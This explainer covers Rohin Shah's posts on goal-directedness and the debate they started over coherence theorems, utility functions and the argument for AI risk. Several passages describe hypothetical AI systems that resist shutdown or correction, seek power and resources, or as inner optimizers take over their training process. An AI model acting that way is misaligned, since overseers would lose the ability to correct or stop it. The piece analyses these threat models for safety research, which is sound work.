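# Rohin Shah and the effort to define goal-directedness in AI alignment

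## What is goal-directed behavior, and why does the argument for AI risk need it?

In AI safety research, behavior is goal-directed if an observer can predict it, even in new situations, by asking what would best achieve some goal. Someone who knows that a chess player wants to win can predict that the player will take an undefended queen, even in a position new to both of them. The idea matters because a common argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic begins with a system that pursues a goal. In four blog posts from December 2018 and January 2019, the computer scientist Rohin Shah asked what it means to pursue a goal and whether an intelligent system has to do so.

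Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. According to his CHAI profile page, he researched AI systems that learn to assist a person without initially knowing what the person wants. He now works at Google DeepMind, where he led the artificial general intelligence safety and alignment team when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025.

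The four posts belong to *Value Learning*, a sequence Shah put together for other safety researchers. Its first part asks whether people could give an AI the right utility function, roughly a complete scoring of how good each outcome is, by inferring one from human behavior. Shah calls this project ambitious value learning, and he became pessimistic about it, partly because behavior alone does not reveal what a person values. Daniel Filan pointed out in a 2020 interview with Shah that a person who acts perfectly on one set of preferences behaves exactly like a person who holds the opposite preferences and always does the worst thing by them. The right function would not be enough in practice either. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an early post in the sequence, warns that a system might act on its estimate of the function before the learning had settled, or meet situations so unlike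 its training that the estimate no longer held.

The second part, "Goals vs Utility Functions", is about whether an AI needs such a function. It opens with *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, from the beginning of December 2018. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* followed on 3 December, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* in early January 2019, and *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* on 7 January.

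### Some terms

The debate uses a few terms from decision theory. A policy is a rule that determines which action a system takes after any given history, and a history is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far. A blackjack dealer follows a simple policy of taking another card on 16 or less and stopping on 17 or more. A card counter bets according to the history, meaning every card since the last shuffle. Someone who has just sat down sees only the world state, a snapshot consisting of the cards now on the table.

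A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a wedding guest rates arriving on time at 10, arriving a little late at 8 and missing the ceremony at 0. The train has a 70% chance of being on time and otherwise does not run, while a taxi always arrives a little late. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by probability. The train's is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the taxi's is 8, so an expected utility maximizer takes the taxi.

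Convergent instrumental subgoals are subgoals that are useful for almost any goal. Saving money is an everyday example, because it helps both a person who wants to open a bakery and one who wants to sail around the world. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) gives the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI might gather resources, improve itself and try to stay switched on, though nobody asked it to.

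### The Misspecified Goal argument

Shah's name for the argument under examination is the Misspecified Goal argument. He states it in one sentence, which unpacks into five steps:

1. A very intelligent AI system will be able to make long-term plans and carry them out.
2. It will use that ability to achieve a goal.
3. The people who build it will get the goal at least slightly wrong.
4. Over a long period, the best way to achieve a slightly wrong goal can be very bad for people, and it will usually include convergent instrumental subgoals such as acquiring resources and staying switched on.
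5. People will try to correct or stop the system, so it will work against them.

Step 2 is the assumption Shah wants to isolate. It is easy to miss because his one-sentence version of the argument, like most versions, mentions the system's goals only in passing while explaining what goes wrong with them. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) complains that writers on AI risk seldom state the assumption but still draw inferences from it, which makes it hard to question. He had held it himself. He told Filan that when he joined CHAI, he expected any superintelligent system to look like an expected utility maximizer. On that view, people can choose only the utility function, and the whole problem is finding the right one.

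The later steps depend on step 2 more than they appear to. A small error matters so much in step 4 because the system pursues an outcome with great skill for a long time. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, contrasts this system with an AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI depends mainly on motives for rejecting certain actions, and the essay argues that a project relying on those motives can tolerate far more error than one relying on long-term aims for the world.

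When a reader asked Shah for a citation for the argument, he answered that he had looked briefly and found no good one. He had met it mostly in conversation, especially with people who shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its early warnings about AI. Within weeks, in his Alignment Newsletter of Christmas 2018, he recommended an introduction by the journalist Kelsey Piper that made a related argument, that the right goal is hard to specify and that goal-driven behavior leads to dangerous instrumental subgoals. He said the piece would probably become the article he gave to newcomers.

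That recommendation is consistent with Shah's position. In the same exchange, he wrote that he agrees with the Misspecified Goal argument "conditional on the AI having goals". He found some other arguments for working on AI risk more compelling, but set them aside to clarify this one. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, in August 2019 he estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those who worry about the long-term future. He called the number extremely rough.

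### Searching for the best action

If the argument holds for systems with goals, it is important to say which systems have them. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah rejects an obvious definition, that a system is goal-directed if it searches over its possible actions and takes the one that scores highest on some measure of goodness. He finds this kind of search neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness.

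Shah argues that behavior can be goal-directed without an internal search that rates actions against an explicit goal. Many humans pursue goals, but he sees no goal built into the brain for rating actions. To show that search is not sufficient either, he describes an agent that searches its available actions for one that starts with the letter "A". The agent has a definite measure of goodness, but it is not trying to bring anything about. If "advance" were renamed "go forward", the agent would choose something else, even though advancing would have the same consequences.

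The example is a little contrived, and one reader proposed forbidding any measure of goodness that depends on how the program labels things, which would rule out the letter "A". Shah took more seriously the case of the approval-directed agent, which chooses whatever action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly. In an early version of his post, he treated search as sufficient for goal-directedness, but he withdrew the claim when a reader pointed out that it would make approval-directed agents goal-directed.

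Shah wanted to exclude such assistants from the goal-directed category because their aim belongs to someone else. If the overseer changes her mind, a well-functioning assistant changes course with her and has no reason to resist. Critics replied that doing what another agent likes is a goal like any other, and Shah later mostly agreed. He would no longer call such a system "not goal-directed", though he still thinks it differs in an important way from a system with a goal of its own. His concession matters for the risk argument because it means that some goal-directed systems may have little reason to resist correction.

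### Two ways to play TicTacToe

Shah bases his own proposal on behavior and introduces it with two programs that play TicTacToe. One program uses minimax, a standard method for two-player games. It takes the current board and the rules, works through every possible continuation, assuming the opponent always makes the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other program is a lookup table that stores one move for every board position. If somebody filled in the table with minimax's choices, the two programs would play every ordinary game identically.

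If the winning rule is reversed, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program takes the new rule as an input, runs the same calculation and still plays perfectly. The table still contains the old moves, so when it has two marks in a line and the third square is free, it completes the line and loses. Shah comments that the minimax program looks as if it is trying to win and the table does not.

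Saying that the table's goal is to make the moves it lists only restates the policy. An observer would still have to look up each move, whereas the description "it is trying to win" lets an observer work out good moves under rules the program has never played by. Another reader suggested that a goal must have been involved somewhere, since something selected this table from all the possible ones. Shah agreed, and added that the goal need not be inside the AI system or be long-term. The person who filled in the table wanted to win at TicTacToe, and the table kept making the same moves after those moves had stopped serving that purpose.

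Shah therefore settles on calling a system goal-directed if there is some goal such that one can predict the system's behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. New circumstances matter because the argument for AI risk is a prediction about them. For example, one worry is that an AI that fetches coffee will prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The AI may never have encountered that situation in training. If it resembles the minimax player, its goal is good evidence of what it will do, but if it resembles the lookup table, its past success at fetching coffee is almost no evidence. Shah noted in 2018 that the AI systems of the time were particularly bad at generalizing to new situations, which made them more like the lookup table.

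Under this characterization, a system that behaves erratically in unfamiliar conditions counts as less goal-directed, though erratic behavior is a concern in any machine that controls something important. Shah's distinction identifies which systems the Misspecified Goal argument applies to, and systems it does not apply to can still be dangerous for other reasons.

### Why power is a consequence

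Shah treats the pursuit of power and resources, which is what people fear, as a consequence of goal-directedness rather than its definition. He thinks a system pursuing some goal over a long period would probably seek both, and would probably also try to improve its own algorithms. But power helps with many different goals, so a system's search for power does not show which goal it has, and predictions depend on knowing the particular goal.

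Power-seeking should also be kept out of the definition of goal-directedness because including it would make "goal-directed systems seek power" true by definition, so the claim would not describe anything about real machines. If power-seeking is treated as a consequence of goal-directedness instead, the claim can be false. The minimax program is clearly goal-directed, but it can only make marks on a board of nine squares, and no resource it could acquire there would help it win. For goals to lead to power-seeking, a system also needs a long time horizon and a wide range of possible actions.

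Shah finds the idea of power most useful for thinking about inner optimizers. A training process that searches a very large range of possible programs may find one that runs its own search, for something close to, but not quite, what the designers wanted. The training process still controls that program, and Shah expects the program to do no major harm unless it can take over the training process, which would look a lot like accumulating power. He calls his discussion of this extremely imprecise.

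### A fact about the system, or about the observer

People who say that a system pursues a goal may be claiming that the goal can be used to predict the system's behavior accurately and precisely across many new situations. They may also say it because they do not know how the system works, and often have no better way to predict its behavior than to imagine someone trying to bring about the result.

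Shah collects cases in which people gave up that second kind of description once they understood the mechanism. People once attributed rain and wind to gods. Living things seemed to need an intelligent designer until the theory of natural selection, which also supports predictions that an appeal to purpose could not, such as how long an evolutionary change should take. Feats of mental arithmetic are less impressive after the performer has explained the trick. The same happens with AI techniques. OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. An observer who knows this can guess that it never met certain tactics, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. Describing the program as wanting to win does not suggest this weakness.

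In the closing post of the sequence, from February 2019, Shah applies the point to a pocket calculator. For most purposes, it works to describe the calculator as having the goal of giving correct answers. But that description also implies that the calculator will still answer 8 to 5 + 3 after someone has hit it with a hammer, when anyone who knows what a calculator is would expect no answer.

If the Misspecified Goal argument rests on this kind of ignorance, it is weak. The argument would be that we do not know what a superintelligent system will do, so we model it as pursuing a goal; a system that pursues a goal gathers power, so we should expect catastrophe. But a model that people adopt because they lack a better one deserves the least trust in extreme and unfamiliar conditions, which is where this argument applies it. The reasoning would also mean that every intelligent system gathers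 power by definition, and Shah thinks an intelligent system that doesn't is clearly possible in principle. He doubts that anyone would endorse the argument in this form, but he suspects it seems plausible partly because people habitually use "pursues a goal" as the default description of anything that does something impressive.

The argument is strong on the other reading. If predictions based on a goal have been accurate for a system in many situations that were new to it, that record supports the prediction that the system will resist being switched off, provided that resistance serves the goal and the system is able to resist. Researchers can partly test which reading applies by putting a system in new circumstances, predicting its behavior from a supposed goal, and checking whether those predictions are more accurate than predictions based on how the system was built and trained.

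Such a test needs a list of admissible goals. Shah writes that "human well-being" should count as a goal, while "pick actions that start with the letter A" and "follow this particular policy" should not, but he acknowledges that he does not know of a theoretical way to separate them. This is a serious gap because any behavior maximizes some utility function, as he shows in his next post, so every system passes the test if goals are unrestricted. Simplicity alone cannot separate the two kinds, because the rule about the letter "A" is very simple and Shah wants to exclude it, though he relies on simplicity when he dismisses the lookup table's supposed goal as weird and complicated.

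## Does intelligence or coherence make a system goal-directed?

Some researchers thought that mathematics had already settled which systems have goals. On their view, any sufficiently intelligent system must maximize expected utility, so it must be pursuing something. Shah attacks this inference in his second post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. The argument runs as follows:

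1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility follows a dominated strategy. Some other strategy never does worse by the agent's own standards, and in at least one situation it does better.
2. People should not expect to notice such a failure in a superintelligent agent, because if they could notice it, so could the agent.
3. A superintelligent agent will therefore look to people like an expected utility maximizer.
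4. Expected utility maximizers are dangerous if their utility function is even slightly wrong.

Step 1 comes from the coherence arguments, which usually start with an example about trading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes someone who would pay a cent to have an apple instead of a banana, a banana instead of a cherry, and a cherry instead of an apple. This person starts with an apple and pays a cent to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. They are back to having an apple, have lost three cents, and are willing to make the same trades again.

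The best-known theorem in this area comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of an apple and a 50% chance of a cherry, and they set four conditions on its preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The fruit trader violates this condition.
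- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when there is some utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

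Shah regards the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so a full description of an agent's choices would list which outcome it chooses from each pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent meets the four conditions, ten utilities determine its choices between all of them. The theorem doesn't restrict what those utilities are, whereas the argument for AI risk is mostly about which outcomes an AI would rank highest.

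### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah shows that every policy maximizes some utility function. Given a policy, he defines U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise. The policy then earns 1 at every time step, and no other policy can earn more.

One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose its motors follow a list of random numbers, and it twitches twice, each time to the left or to the right. The list happens to make it twitch left first and then right, and it would also have twitched right on the second step if the first twitch had gone the other way. There are four possible sequences:

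| First twitch | Second twitch | Utility at step 1 | Utility at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left | Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's own sequence has the highest total utility, so the robot perfectly maximizes expected utility. A robot with a different list would also do this, but for a different utility function.

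A co-author of an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out a technical problem in the comments. Suppose that twitching left breaks the robot and ends its run, while twitching right allows it two more steps. The policy twitches left and earns 1 in total. An agent that maximized U could earn 2 by twitching right, which earns 0, and then following the policy for two steps, so it would deviate from the policy to keep running. Keeping utility at 0 on every step after a deviation fixes this, because the second total becomes 0. Shah agreed. He had been assuming an agent that runs forever, for which he thought either version worked.

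Another reader worried that a twitching robot might be a threat, since it could seize resources to make sure it could keep twitching. Shah replied that a superintelligent agent trying to maximize its twitching would be dangerous, but that motors connected to random numbers are not trying to do anything. A utility function can describe what the robot does, but it plays no part in causing it. If the robot breaks down, an observer can choose a function that gives a 1 to breaking down at that moment.

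### Histories and world states

The construction depends on letting the utility function reward anything in the history. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions then exclude almost no observable behavior. In a deterministic world there are no lotteries to choose between, so the main condition left is transitivity. An observer who sees an agent bring about one history can rank that history above all the others, which never produces a cycle. Even the fruit trader may prefer histories that contain a round of trades.

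Preferences over world states are more restrictive. After a round of trades, the trader's world state contains the same apple and three cents less. If the trader values money at all, no utility function over world states can make the round worthwhile. One commenter therefore urged Shah to consider only utility functions of the world state, with no record of the actions that led to it. Shah asked why anyone should assume that an AI has such preferences. He thought there might be good reasons, for example that people will want to build such systems, but he would take those as direct reasons to expect goal-directed behavior, with no need for a theorem.

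### What follows

Shah concludes that knowing a system is intelligent, or that it maximizes the expectation of some utility function, is not enough to infer that it has goals. The twitching robot and the agent from his previous post that picks actions starting with the letter "A" both maximize the expectation of a utility function, but neither is goal-directed in his sense.

Shah argues that these systems, which may seem too stupid to be relevant, could in principle be intelligent. Such a system could contain an excellent model of the world and of how to change it, even if the model had no effect on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about people, or about the processes that produce agents, and he wants those who rely on it to say so. He makes an exception for a system that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes its expectation. Such a function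 has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down, and he expects simple functions to lead to goal-directed behavior most of the time.

The same distinction affects step 4. If a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, mistakenly assigning 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe makes the function slightly wrong, but results in only a sore toe. Errors become catastrophic when they concern something high-level, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, and a function with that kind of error already describes a goal. Shah finds the same assumption in Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, a well-known source for the claim that AI systems will protect their utility functions from change. Omohundro begins by defining an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals.

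None of this means that AI is safe. Shah later wrote that he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, and that his post shows only that arguments for AI risk are based on intuitions, not provable theorems. Many readers thought he was claiming more, and the title may have contributed. It originally used "imply" instead of "entail". A commenter suggested "entail" in 2021 because people often use "imply" to mean "make more likely", while Shah meant logical implication. Ronny Fernandez quotes the old wording in his 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, where he accepts the logic but proposes counting only the simplest explanation of a system's behavior.

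### What Yudkowsky had claimed

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who has proposed a formal definition of goal-directedness, agreed with Shah's logic but doubted that it addressed Yudkowsky's claim. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming that a goal-directed agent must be an expected utility maximizer, which is the reverse of inferring goals from utility maximization. Wei Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky's claim was about agents shaped by strong optimization, not all intelligent agents. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75 percent that an AI powerful enough to affect human survival would be such an agent.

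Shah answered that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky had made it. He used to hear people make the whole argument, from superintelligence to catastrophe, fairly often. One of Yudkowsky's talks mentions that the AI's programmers give it "objects of concern", which introduces the assumption about goals, but Shah thought this mention was easy to miss.

### Coherence over time

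Yudkowsky's claim is about what people will observe an agent doing, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to preferences between hypothetical lotteries at a single moment. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, tried to connect the two in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He considers a traveler who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. If the traveler's preferences are over world states, the $150 was wasted. If they are over whole courses of events, the traveler may like going in circles, and no behavior is incoherent. Ngo concludes that Yudkowsky must have world states in mind, because Yudkowsky uses circular travel as an example of incoherence.

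But preferences over world states leave out many ordinary goals. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No single state of the world is enough to show whether she has succeeded. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip. The circular journey is incoherent only if those differences do not matter, and no theorem rules out an agent that cares about them a great deal.

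Ngo recommends using Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness, instead of formal coherence, to predict real behavior. He later said he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence were useful, though he stood by the general point. In a revised version, he added that an agent indifferent between all outcomes can do anything and remain coherent.

Wei Dai tried to defend Yudkowsky's argument by treating two courses of events as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world is likely to favor one over the other. A robot's random twitches would then probably count as the same outcome in any order, so no utility function could reward only one order, and Shah's construction would fail. Ngo replied that this depends on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that the coherence argument adds little once those facts are known. Wei Dai's proposal makes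 the claim about coherence meaningful again, but only by assuming much of what the theorem was supposed to show.

### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a coherent system could behave in any way, but argues that coherence can still change which behavior is likely. A system may have conflicting internal preferences even if an observer can find a utility function that fits everything it does. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, and the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple resolves the argument.

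She also imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. These choices are consistent with some utility function, but if the program really prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change its behavior.

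Grace expects such corrections to leave a system much as it was, but with less internal conflict. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on valuing a red ball at about twelve blue ones, and is much less likely to develop a preference for one exact sequence of trades. It then wastes less, so it pursues red and blue balls more effectively and becomes more goal-directed in Shah's sense.

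The strength of this pressure is unclear. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace lists what it requires if nobody intervenes from outside. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to matter to it, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. She allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people violate the independence condition.

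Shah replied that Grace's argument starts with a system that already cares about something, and he had questioned whether intelligence guarantees even that. He doubted, for instance, that the language model GPT-3 cared about things. They then agreed to distinguish having goals weakly, meaning some drive toward something at least some of the time, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence may push a system with weak goals toward pursuing them more consistently and effectively. It probably has no effect on a system with no goals, and neither Shah nor Grace claimed to know how strong the effect is in between.

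Ngo's more basic objection was that Grace relies on preferences that exist inside a system, apart from its behavior, but explains a preference as a tendency to favor certain outcomes. He compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Health points have some connection to real health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Another commenter replied that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should triage patients by something like health points. Ngo agreed that such a proof could help with triage, but he objected to using utility functions to reason about how to design an AI, which he thinks is more like designing the liver.

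### Whether the theorems exist

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, disputes step 1. In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), he finds that none of the theorems that writers on AI safety cite shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments show that a bettor with inconsistent probabilities can be exploited, because the bettor will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

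Completeness is the condition Thornley doubts most. Suppose a collector has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she has what he calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

A preferential gap seems to make her exploitable. She can swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and lose a dollar without going against any preference. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. He proves that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming,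 and she can reason backward from the later ones.

Thornley's claim that some agents are not expected utility maximizers is compatible with Shah's claim that every policy maximizes some utility function. Shah's function reproduces the collector's behavior but not her preferences, which include a gap that no assignment of numbers can represent.

Shah objected to the title in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. He wrote that every theorem has assumptions, and he proved a small theorem of his own, showing that an agent nobody can exploit through a cycle of trades must have preferences without cycles. Thornley replied that this falls well short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. They eventually agreed on the mathematical point that an agent that has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies must be representable as an expected utility maximizer. Shah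 saw the doubt about completeness as a restatement of his 2018 argument that a good reasoner need not have preferences over outcomes at all.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system without it. Jan Kulveit replied that no real agent has complete preferences, because computing them takes resources. Habryka conceded this and added that no real agent is a perfect Bayesian reasoner either. This leaves open how closely a powerful AI would approximate the ideal, which the theorems cannot determine.

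### The missing premise

Yudkowsky commented on Shah's post years later that Shah had missed how the argument works. He wrote that strategies that go in circles score worse in almost any training environment that grades an AI on later outcomes. Biological organisms face similar pressure, which is why they mostly behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires. An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but reinforcement learning would eliminate that preference.

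This is a good reason to expect an AI trained in this way to make fewer circular trades. But training can eliminate a preference only if acting on it lowers the grade, so a strange preference that doesn't lower the grade could survive.

A commenter who defended Shah replied that the case for danger needs two claims, each with its own argument. The first is that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources, and the second is that the agent does care about outcomes. The commenter agreed that the second claim can be argued from how AIs are trained, and expected future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume this in his writings without arguing for it.

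Another commenter objected that "coherence arguments" had always been a broad term that covered reasoning like Yudkowsky's, so Shah's title was false. Filan had raised a milder version of this objection years earlier. His example of a coherence argument was that a sensible agent will not hand over unlimited money for nothing, which he said implies some goal-direction. Shah replied that "coherence theorems" might have been a clearer phrase, because no theorem forbids an agent from giving money to someone it trusts to spend it better.

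Shah's defender illustrated the gap with a pretend stock market in a high school, where the students do not care how much play money they finish with and only want prices to match their favorite funny numbers. They would pass up obvious profits without failing by their own standards. The other commenter answered that these students would soon run out of money and leave the market to those who traded coherently. Shah's defender replied that the question in dispute is whether an AI system will care almost exclusively about outcomes.

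## Can goal-directedness be defined and measured?

Shah's characterization leaves open which goals are admissible and how well a goal has to predict a system's behavior. Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman took up both questions. Shimi (2020), in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, had already announced their group's aims, which were to formalize the intuitions behind the concept and to find out how relevant it is to AI safety. In January 2021 the three published a review of what other people had written on the subject, including philosophers and neuroscientists. They treated intuitions somewhat like experimental data, which a good theory should fit in the simple and obvious cases, and drew from them five tests for any proposed definition:

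1. Restricted goals: not every utility function can count as a goal, because some utility function fits any behavior whatsoever.
2. Explainability: describing a system by its goal should help to predict it, and the advantage over a mechanical description should grow as the system becomes more goal-directed.
3. Generalization: a more goal-directed system should adapt better when its environment changes. Psychologists have long drawn a similar line between habits, which are cheap and inflexible, and goal-directed behavior, which takes more thought but adjusts to new conditions.
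4. Far-sightedness: a more goal-directed system should take account of consequences further in the future.
5. Competence: a system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but a more goal-directed system should pursue the goal more efficiently.

Competence is easy to confuse with having a goal. A novice who loses every chess game may be trying to win as hard as a grandmaster, and Dennett would attribute the difference in their results to what each believes about the board. But if a player sees a checkmate in one move and instead spends twenty moves shuffling her king around, observers have some reason to doubt that she wants to win.

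Shimi and his coauthors collected these tests from the literature without endorsing them. When Shah's newsletter summarized them as properties that a goal-directed system should have, Shimi asked for a correction and Shah made it. Far-sightedness is the most doubtful of the five. Shimi and his coauthors found it almost exclusively in writing on AI safety, where worries about deception and power-seeking depend on long-term plans. A cat stalking a bird is pursuing a goal, even though the hunt will be over in a minute, so it seems better to treat a system's time horizon as separate from whether it is goal-directed.

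### Four proposed definitions

Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what a system will do. To predict a chess computer's move, one could calculate what its physical parts will do, work from the design of its program, or take the intentional stance, which means assuming that it wants to win and asking which move is best. Dennett suggested moving to a more abstract stance only if it makes predictions more accurate or easier to obtain. If the intentional stance works well enough for a system, Dennett counts it as an intentional system whatever is happening inside it, so even a thermostat can qualify.

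This is a behavioral definition, but it does not specify what a goal is or how much better the predictions have to be. People also readily adopt the intentional stance. Users became attached to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and turned people's statements into questions.

Ronny Fernandez offers a more precise version in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as an expected utility maximizer. One program that predicts the behavior of Shah's twitching robot could print "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, give a utility of 1 to the consequences of the robot's actual twitches, and calculate that the robot should twitch. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot is not goal-directed.

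Fernandez also gives a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to someone if their best way of predicting it is to treat it as a utility maximizer. Shah objected that this version is too broad to support an argument for AI risk. Many of his relatives have no better way to model a laptop than as something pursuing a goal, but they need not worry that it will take over the world. The shortest-program version avoids this objection, because the relatives' ignorance does not change which program is shortest. But a commenter pointed out that applying it to a proposed AI would require working out the AI's behavior first, and anyone who could do that could check directly whether the AI would deceive people.

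In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and two colleagues tried a related idea in small simulated worlds, comparing two kinds of explanation for an observed path. A "device" follows a rule that turns its history into probabilities for its next action, while an "agent" learns about its surroundings and pursues a reward. The method gave simpler explanations higher starting probabilities, then updated them based on the path. It classified running in circles as device behavior and going straight to a particular place as agent behavior, with other paths in between.

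Richard Ngo's definition is mostly about what happens inside a system. He lists six traits, each a matter of degree: awareness of being part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to large and distant effects, internal unity behind a single plan, and flexibility when circumstances change. Ngo defines goals in terms of the system's own concepts, so they can include rules of conduct as well as states of the world. Checking a system's goals would require a way to find those concepts inside it.

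Vanessa Kosoy's proposal is a formula. A policy π has "goal-directed intelligence" of at least g if there are some beliefs ζ and some utility function U such that, for every policy π′:

if E<sub>ζπ′</sub>[U] ≥ E<sub>ζπ</sub>[U], then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

- ζ is a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to possible environments before any observation.
- E<sub>ζπ</sub>[U] is the expected utility of following π, given those probabilities.
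- K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something, such as a policy or a utility function.
- ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, a standard starting point that favors simple environments, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures in bits how far ζ departs from it.

In words, any policy that achieves the goal at least as well as π must be at least g bits longer than the goal and beliefs combined. If the goal and beliefs take 200 bits in total, and the shortest policy that does as well as π takes 1,000 bits, then g is 800.

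Shah's trick of writing a policy into its own utility function does not produce a high score under this formula. The policies that do as well as π include π itself, so π has to be g bits longer than U. A utility function that spells out the whole policy is about as long as the policy, which leaves g near zero. Short programs cannot score highly either, because g cannot exceed the length of π. The minimax program for TicTacToe needs little more than the rules and a search procedure, so its score is low, although Shah considers it clearly goal-directed. Kosoy's quantity therefore mixes goal-directedness with how hard the behavior is to produce.

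Kosoy also proved that when two policies are measured against the same goal and beliefs, the one with the higher score has the higher expected utility. If π₁ scores higher than π₂, then some policy does at least as well as π₂ but is too short to do as well as π₁, so π₁ must do better than π₂.

| Proposal | Restricted goals | Explainability | Generalization | Far-sightedness | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
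| Intentional stance | Does not define a goal | Strong | Strong | Not addressed | Fits efficient systems best |
| Utility maximization as simplest explanation | Only simple utility functions, with no settled measure of simplicity | Strong | Strong | Not addressed | Fits efficient systems best |
| Ngo's six traits | Built from the system's concepts, so hard to check | Good | Strong | Required | Efficiency should follow from the traits |
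| Kosoy's formula | A utility function and a prior | Unclear unless the score is infinite | Good for a fixed goal | Not addressed | Efficiency rises with the score |

Shimi, Campolo and Collman found Kosoy's formula and the version based on utility maximization particularly promising. They did not expect one definition to satisfy everyone. Dennett counts a thermostat as goal-directed, but most structural definitions require an internal search, which a thermostat doesn't run.

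### Which should come first, the concept or the argument?

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, questioned the whole method. He would look for a definition that makes the standard arguments for AI risk work, and if there isn't one, conclude that the arguments are wrong. Shah took a similar view in his newsletter. He thought the five tests might be useful for finding definitions, but he would choose the definition that makes the risk argument work best.

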